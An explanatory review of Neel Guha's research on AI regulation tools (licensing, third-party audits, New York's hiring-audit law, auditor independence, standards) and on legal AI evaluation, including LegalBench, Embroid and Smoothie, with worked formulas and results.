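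The description is fair, though it rests on two cases. No law required OpenAI to wait, and its stated reason for waiting was its continuing work with the government, not fear of export controls. But a company that had just watched a competitor lose its newest products would have been unwise to refuse. The arrangement lacks the predictability of ordinary licensing. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that outsiders still could not tell which models it covers, who may see it, or when an update needs a fresh review.

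These events support only part of the article's analysis. By testing for hacking ability alone, the government avoided writing a standard for every use, and it gave the decision to an agency that already has experts in the subject. The staffing problem may therefore be smaller for a narrow danger than the article suggests. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear what resources the testing will get.

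The article also discusses industry capture of a licensing agency at length but says little about a government using licences against a company it dislikes. Conner worries about this because the administration was already in court with Anthropic over an attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk". He writes for an advocacy group that opposes the administration, and he concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Still, his remedies of mandatory disclosure of restrictions, court review and a possible override by Congress would suit any licensing bill.

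### New York's hiring audits

Anyone reading an audit bill should check who does the audit. In a first-party audit, a company's own employees examine its system. In a second-party audit, a customer examines a supplier's system, as when a government agency tests a tool it wants to buy. In a third-party audit, an outsider who is supposed to be independent examines the system. In financial accounting, independence means the auditor takes no money from the company except the audit fee.

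New York City's Local Law 144 requires third-party bias audits of AI hiring tools. The city twice delayed enforcement while employers and others asked what the audits should contain. Its final rule, published in April 2023, settled on the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 30 percent of women and 50 percent of men, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6, below the federal guideline of 0.8. The city requires the employer to publish this ratio, but not to raise it to 0.8 or stop using the tool.

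A program that chose applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1, however badly those applicants did the job. The ratio also doesn't show whether the employer has a legitimate need for the selection method or whether a less discriminatory method would serve as well, both of which matter in discrimination law. It is unstable when there are few applicants. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.6, and selecting one more woman raises it to 0.8. The city's rule also covers combinations of sex and race, where groups are often this small.

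Guha and colleagues see a possible benefit in such audits that the New York law misses. A rejected applicant who sues usually has to prove that a less discriminatory alternative existed, which is very hard without access to the algorithm. An audit law could make employers look for and document such alternatives. It is also unclear whether employers are the right people to do this, since many buy their tools from vendors who know far more about how the tools work.

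Later findings on compliance are discouraging. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers, and they found audit reports from only 18. The missing reports do not prove violations, because employers have a lot of discretion to decide whether the law covers their tool, but that discretion is a serious weakness. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

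### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from India, where Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a randomized trial of auditors who measured pollution from industrial plants. Normally each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In the trial, some plants got a randomly assigned auditor who was paid from a central pool, and other inspectors sometimes checked the auditor's readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants polluted less. Guha and colleagues attribute the improvement to the source of the auditors' pay, but the trial also changed how auditors were assigned and checked, so a bill that copied only the payment scheme might achieve less.

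Two audits of hiring software show how companies can influence audits of their own products. HireVue advertised that its software had passed a civil rights audit, but it appears to have severely limited the audit's scope, and it made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading the report. Pymetrics, another vendor, called its auditors neutral but framed the questions they asked. It also lobbied for New York's audit law after building its own audit tool.

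Independent auditors can still be inconsistent. Daniel Ho, who co-wrote the article, found that health inspectors who observed identical conditions disagreed 60 percent of the time on whether to cite a major violation. Training and peer review improved their accuracy and consistency in a randomized trial. Kitchens are much easier to inspect than language models, and the inspectors had a written code to apply.

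Government auditors would avoid the conflict of interest, but Guha and his coauthors think the number of systems would overwhelm them. They prefer private auditors overseen by a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal. Firms that audit public companies must register with the board, follow its standards and let it inspect their work. In 2022 it inspected more than 200 firms and reviewed over 800 audits.

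Researchers have found that the board's inspections improve audits, yet it expected to find deficiencies in 40 percent of the audits it inspected in 2022. A deficiency generally means that the auditor lacked enough evidence for an opinion, not that the company's accounts were wrong, and the board picks many audits because they look risky. Even so, these auditors have detailed standards and decades of practice. Auditors of AI have neither, so they will probably do worse at first. Guha and his coauthors' concern about volume is much weaker for the few companies that build the most advanced models, because a small board could oversee their auditors.

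### Waiting for standards

Legislators often leave the details of an audit to standards bodies, where experts, mostly from industry, agree on definitions and tests. This takes time. US agencies began research on automated fingerprint matching in 1967 and published a standard for fingerprint ridges in 1986, but airports and visa offices did not all collect ten fingerprints until 2008. Two international standards bodies have worked on AI through a joint committee since 2017. Taking part is also expensive, at an estimated $300,000 or more a year for one engineer, so large companies have more say.

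More time won't settle every question. The international definition of bias is a "systematic difference in treatment" of some people or groups compared with others. An auditor applying it must still decide whether a lending program should approve equal shares of two groups or make equally few mistakes about each. These goals are often incompatible. Engineers can work out the consequences of each choice, but they have no special authority to choose. Guha and colleagues argue that a legislature that enacts only general principles leaves the choice to companies and agencies.

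The European Union's AI Act depends heavily on such standards. Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing "harmonised standards" for high-risk systems, and a company that follows them is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were late.

Auditors can avoid the problem by checking whether a company follows its own internal controls, as SOC 2 certification does in cybersecurity. This approach adapts easily to new technology, but a company with weak controls can pass by following them.

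### The auditors due by 31 December

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The promise carries out an accord they signed with President Trump in September. Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January.

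The plan has most of the weaknesses that Guha and colleagues describe. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that each company hires its own auditor and that nobody faces a penalty for missing the deadline. The deadline for auditors falls a month before the one for control standards. A White House task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission oversees the accord, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Trump unveils AI task force*, but it is not a board that inspects auditors' work. The arrangement can still be useful if the auditors get real access to the models and publish what they find. A bill that built on it should at least stop companies from choosing their own auditors or buying other services from them.

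### Four tools that turn into one another

Guha and colleagues end by questioning how distinct their own categories are. A registration rule becomes a disclosure rule if the agency publishes what it receives. A duty to disclose scores on specified tests works much like an audit, and an audit works like a licence if the government must review it before a model's release. Names can also mislead. Pesticide makers "register" their products with the Environmental Protection Agency, but the process resembles licensing because the agency weighs costs and benefits and can refuse.

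A reader of a bill should check who sees the information, who verifies it and whether anyone can stop a release, rather than rely on the bill's title. The June order describes a voluntary framework and disclaims licensing, yet OpenAI held back the broad launch of GPT-5.6 until the administration approved it.

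## Measuring legal reasoning in language models and correcting their errors

A rule that requires audits or licences needs a test that separates good systems from bad ones. Much of Guha's technical work is writing such tests for law. This work complements the policy article by showing how much effort even a fairly narrow test takes and how much it still misses.

### Building LegalBench

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers that researchers use to score and compare models. Older legal benchmarks mostly suited programs that needed training on many labelled examples. Others borrowed professional tests such as the bar exam, which don't always resemble what lawyers would use a language model for. The prototype of *LegalBench* (Guha, Ho and colleagues, 2022) had 44 tasks and came with an open invitation to contribute more. In the 2023 *LegalBench* paper, Guha, Nyarko and colleagues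 presented 162 tasks from 36 sources and tested 20 models on them.

The paper has 40 co-authors, partly because they include the legal professionals who supplied tasks. Some tasks reuse public data, others use cases and documents that legal scholars had coded by hand for their own research and never released, and the rest are new. The contributors shared the work partly to avoid the cost of labelling, which an earlier project put at $2 million for about 500 contracts.

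American lawyers often analyse a case in four steps: spotting the issue, recalling the rule, applying it to the facts and stating a conclusion. LegalBench tests each step separately and also tests two skills that fit this scheme less well. The table gives the three commercial models' 2023 scores out of 100.

| Type of reasoning | What the model has to do | Tasks | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
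| Issue-spotting | Decide whether facts raise a certain legal question | 17 | 82.9 | 60.9 | 58.1 |
| Rule-recall | State a rule, or say whether it exists in a given place | 5 | 59.2 | 46.3 | 57.7 |
| Rule-application | Explain how a rule applies to facts (score for correctness) | 12 | 82.2 | 58.5 | 61.4 |
| Rule-conclusion | Give the legal outcome only | the same 12 | 89.9 | 78.0 | 79.5 |
| Interpretation | Extract or classify what a legal text provides | 118 | 75.2 | 72.6 | 67.4 |
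| Rhetorical understanding | Identify what part of a legal argument is doing | 10 | 79.4 | 66.7 | 68.9 |

Nearly three quarters of the tasks test interpretation, mostly of contracts, merger agreements and privacy policies. A single average over all 162 tasks would therefore be a poor measure of whether a model knows the law.

### The hearsay task

American courts generally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement introduced to prove that what it asserts is true. One item in LegalBench concerns a claim that Henry negligently hit Kelly with his car. The evidence is Kelly's statement that a witness reported seeing Henry on his phone while driving. The model receives written instructions, a few solved examples and this item, and must answer yes or no to whether the evidence is hearsay. A program compares the answer with the lawyers' label, which is yes.

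To turn the answers into a score, Guha and colleagues use

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of "yes" items correct + share of "no" items correct)

The hearsay task has 94 items, 41 of them hearsay. The published results imply that GPT-4 got 37 of those 41 right and 41 of the other 53, for a balanced accuracy of about 84 percent. GPT-3.5 got 32 right in each group, for a balanced accuracy of about 69 percent. A model that always answered no would be right on 56 percent of the items, but its balanced accuracy would be 50 percent.

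GPT-4 answered 84 percent of the items correctly overall, but its accuracy varied widely by type of item. It was right on all 19 items about conduct that communicates nothing, and on only 9 of the 20 about statements that a party introduces for some purpose other than their truth, which is worse than chance. For example, if a mechanic told a driver "your brakes are failing", a lawyer may introduce the remark only to show that the driver knew of the danger. The authors note that the groups are too small for firm conclusions, but a lawyer who saw only the overall score would trust the model on a type of item it often got wrong.

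For rule-application, the model must also explain its answer, and a person with legal training marks the explanation using a guide. GPT-4 correctly answered that Henry's case involved hearsay, but its explanation failed the separate mark for analysis because it didn't connect being on the phone to negligence. The paper describes one law-trained marker, so it is hard to know how often a second would have agreed.

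### How the scores have aged

GPT-4 led every category in 2023, but larger models did not always score higher. Flan-T5-XXL, an open model with 11 billion parameters, beat GPT-3.5 and Claude-1 at issue-spotting and rhetorical understanding. All of these models are now obsolete, so their scores are a poor guide to the models a law firm can buy in 2026.

All three commercial models already averaged at least 88 percent on the 38 tasks about contract clauses, which make up nearly a quarter of LegalBench. Those tasks probably do little to distinguish today's leading models. GPT-4 averaged only 47.8 percent on the multiple-choice questions about merger agreements. Harder tasks like these are a better starting point than the overall average for comparing new models.

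The prompt also affects a model's score. When Guha and colleagues rewrote five tasks in plain English, GPT-3.5 did better on four of them, by up to 21 points, and substantially worse on the fifth. For a smaller model, using different solved examples in the prompt changed one score by more than 20 points. A law that set a pass mark without fixing the prompt would let a developer search for a prompt that gets its model a passing score.

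Some tasks were online before the commercial developers trained their models, so a model may have seen the answers. The LegalBench paper lists other limits. The benchmark has no long documents, though contracts and judicial opinions can run to hundreds of pages. It is in English and leans towards American law. It also contains only questions with an objectively correct answer, whereas much of what clients pay for is judgement on questions that have none.

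A later benchmark partly addresses the first complaint. Zheng, Guha and colleagues presented *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* in 2025, according to Guha's CV. Retrieval means finding the relevant legal text before answering, which is closer to research than classifying a clause someone has already selected. In 2026, however, Guha and two of those co-authors listed it among benchmarks that reuse legal data in ways that don't closely mirror real work.

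*LegalBench2* (Guha, 2026) is a new benchmark that addresses the problem of judgement by having several expert attorneys compare pairs of responses, then ranking the responses by their preferences. Its tasks include litigation, arbitration and legal aid. Because attorneys disagree, Guha also proposes separate rankings of models for individual attorneys. These reflect the disagreement better than a single answer key, but a regulator could not easily use them, since a model might pass by one attorney's standards and fail by another's.

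Guha is also one of 21 authors, many of them law professors, of a preprint whose title gives its main result, *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*. Professors are a demanding comparison, and the result would have been hard to imagine from the 2023 scores. But readers can prefer an answer without checking it. They may like it because it is clear and complete, even when it is confidently wrong.

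### Who should run the tests

Most lawyers buy finished products, and they can't tell from a benchmark of bare models which product to trust. In *There is no free benchmark* (July 2026), Guha, Zhang and colleagues argued that legal AI lacks "legibility", meaning public test results for the systems people commonly use. They describe an academic study in which a Thomson Reuters research tool made things up in 33 percent of queries. The company replied that its own tests showed errors in about 10 percent. Different questions may explain the gap, but nobody outside the company can tell, because it did not say how it built its tests.

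Another company, Paxton AI, advertised accuracy above 94 percent on what it called a Stanford benchmark. The task was to recognise when one case explicitly overrules another, and a program that only counts words does it almost perfectly. LegalBench includes a task of the same kind.

These examples show how much depends on whoever designs the test. That person picks the tasks, the questions, the procedure, the measurements and the systems, and decides how much to publish. Guha and colleagues go through the candidates and find a serious problem with each:

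- Vendors have the money and skill, but they profit from easy tests.
- Law firms know how lawyers use the tools, but they compete with one another and would rather keep good information to themselves.
- Academics are more independent. They often cannot get access to the products, though, and journals give little credit for testing last year's benchmark on this year's systems.
- Public bodies have a duty to the public but lack technical staff.

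They conclude that the right arrangement depends on the budget. With plenty of money, they would copy the face recognition tests that the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since 1994. Vendors submit their systems, and NIST tests them on private data so that nobody can train on the answers. With about a tenth of the money, a consortium could divide the work, with public bodies choosing the tasks, academics designing the tests, and law firms supplying funds and lawyers. With about a hundredth, they would give grants for narrow tests, starting with tools for people who cannot afford a lawyer.

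The argument rests on incentives and examples rather than data, but it is persuasive about vendors and law firms. The NIST model is harder to transfer to law than it looks. Outsiders can accept a secret answer key for matching photographs fairly easily, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't, but lawyers dispute the answers to legal questions, and a secret key would hide those disputes. The law also varies by place and time, and the authors point out that a full test of eviction advice might need new answers for every county, every year.

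Independence is an issue for Guha's own work too. Casetext, a legal AI company, helped with the GPT-4 tests in the LegalBench paper, and a Casetext employee was a co-author. Guha has also consulted for the company, as the 2026 article discloses. These ties don't make the scores wrong, and anyone can rerun the public tasks. But a bill that barred auditors with ties to the companies they audit would exclude some of the people best able to write the tests.

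### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Expert labels are expensive, so Guha has also worked on ways to do without most of them. One method, weak supervision, combines several unreliable sources of labels, such as simple rules or a model's answers to differently worded prompts. It estimates each source's reliability from how often the sources agree.

Suppose three sources answer yes (+1) or no (−1) to the same questions. Multiply the answers of two sources on each question and take the average, E. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree half the time. If the sources make their mistakes independently, then for source 1

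a₁ = √(E₁₂ × E₁₃ ÷ E₂₃), and accuracy = (1 + a₁) ÷ 2

If sources 1 and 2 agree on 74 percent of questions, 1 and 3 on 66 percent, and 2 and 3 on 62 percent, the averages are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then a₁ is 0.8, which means source 1 is right 90 percent of the time. The same calculation, which uses no labelled questions, gives 80 percent for source 2 and 70 percent for source 3.

The calculation requires every source to do better than guessing, and it depends heavily on the sources making errors independently. If two sources make the same mistakes, their agreement makes both look more accurate than they are.

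### How Embroid corrects predictions

Guha, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Embroid*, apply this idea to a model's answers. Suppose a company wants to know which of several thousand contract clauses give it a right to inspect a supplier's books. A language model labels them all, with some mistakes. Embroid looks for answers that are out of line with the answers to similar clauses, in four steps:

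1. Several smaller models convert each clause into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. For legal tasks the authors used two models trained on legal text.
2. For each clause, the program finds the *k* nearest clauses in each embedding. The authors set *k* to 10.
3. It averages the language model's answers for those neighbours and turns the average into a vote.
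4. It estimates the accuracy of the original answer and of each neighbourhood vote, as in the calculation above, and combines them.

If λ(xᵢ) is the language model's answer for neighbour *i*, the neighbourhood vote is

v = (λ(x₁) + … + λ(xₖ)) ÷ k

vote = +1 if v > τ⁺, −1 if v < τ⁻, and otherwise 0

In the experiments, both thresholds equal the model's average answer over the whole dataset. That average is 0 if half the answers are yes.

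Imagine that the model has answered no for a clause that does grant a right of inspection. In the first embedding it answered yes for 8 of the 10 neighbours, so v = (8 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.6 and the vote is yes. In the second it answered yes for 7, so v = 0.4 and the vote is again yes. If the estimated accuracies are 70 percent for the original answer and 80 and 75 percent for the two votes, and yes and no are equally common, the odds of yes are

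(0.30 ÷ 0.70) × (0.80 ÷ 0.20) × (0.75 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 5.1

or about 84 percent. The combined evidence favours changing the answer to yes.

The gains were measured in F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Across 95 legal, scientific and general tasks, the average gain was 7.3 points for GPT-JT, a model with 6 billion parameters, and 11.6 for the similar-sized OPT. On 12 tasks, GPT-3.5 gained 4.9 points, and its score rose in about 81 percent of trials. Consulting the neighbours through a plain majority vote produced 65 to 78 percent of the gain, depending on the model, and estimating each source's accuracy added the rest.

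### When smoothing fails

Embroid works only if a clause's neighbours usually have the same correct label and the model usually labels them correctly. If the model is right with probability *a* and a neighbour shares the clause's label with probability *M*, then the neighbour's predicted label matches the clause's true label with probability

a × M + (1 − a) × (1 − M)

For a model that is right 80 percent of the time, this is 74 percent when *M* is 0.9 but only 56 percent when *M* is 0.6. At 50 percent, the neighbours are no better than chance. Legal text is risky in this respect because a clause that permits inspection and one that forbids it may differ by a single word.

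The model may also be wrong about a whole group of similar items. Guha and colleagues tested this with artificial data in two clusters. As they raised the model's error rate in one cluster, Embroid's accuracy fell below the model's own. This could happen in the hearsay task, where GPT-4 was wrong on 11 of the 20 statements that a party introduced for another purpose. If those statements were one another's neighbours, the votes would tend to confirm its mistakes.

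The paper tests Embroid on sentence classification tasks, chosen because embeddings can capture what matters in them, so the reported gains are likely to be higher than a user would see on an arbitrary legal task. The accuracy estimates also assume that Embroid's votes are independent, which is unlikely to be fully true because the votes all derive from the same model's answers.

### Choosing among models with Smoothie

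A related method helps a user who has several models and no answer key. Guha, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Smoothie*, convert each model's written answer into an embedding and measure how far apart the answers are. If errors are independent, the average squared distance of model 1 from the unknown correct answer is

½ × (d₁₂ + d₁₃ − d₂₃)

where d₁₂ is the average squared distance between the answers of models 1 and 2. If d₁₂ and d₁₃ are both 5 and d₂₃ is 8, model 1 is at distance 1, while the same formula puts the other two at 4. Smoothie picks model 1. It can do this once for a whole task or separately for each question, using the most similar questions as a guide.

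Smoothie found the best model in 9 of 14 tests, which covered seven tasks with two groups of models. One task, from LegalBench, was to extract the term that a court was defining. In the group of larger models, Smoothie's choice scored 70.9 percent, compared with 58.5 for a random choice and 69.4 for choosing with 50 labelled examples. Picking a model for each question raised accuracy on a mixture of tasks by about 10 points over a random choice, and beat the best single model by 1.8 points among the larger models and 6.4 among the smaller ones.

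If two models make the same mistake and a third is right, the formula scores the two that agree higher. Guha and colleagues acknowledge that they assume independent errors and suggest extending the method to allow for shared ones. They also ignore price, although a user may reasonably prefer a cheap model that is almost as good.

### Stronger models

Both methods were developed when models made many more mistakes on simple tasks. The most capable model in the Embroid experiments was GPT-3.5, and Smoothie's main tests used models with about 3 or 7 billion parameters, so the methods' value for the leading models of 2026 has to be inferred. The Embroid results offer some evidence. On the same 12 tasks, Embroid raised the score of an older model, J1-Jumbo, from 49.8 to 60.4 and that of GPT-3.5 from 80.6 to 85.5. GPT-3.5 gained less than half as many points, but in both cases Embroid closed between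 a fifth and a quarter of the gap to a perfect score.

Correcting a much stronger model's errors would gain little on tasks like these. The remaining errors may also be harder to fix, because they are more likely to involve difficult points on which the model gets all the similar cases wrong. In that case, using more neighbours would not help, and a lawyer would have to check the answers.

The methods make more sense for small models that an organisation runs on its own computers. A legal aid office or government agency may be unable to send confidential files to an outside company. In Guha and colleagues' tests, Embroid brought a model with 1.3 billion parameters to an average of 68.5, slightly above the 67.8 of a model more than four times its size. Either organisation would still need some labelled files of its own to check whether the corrected answers were good enough to use.
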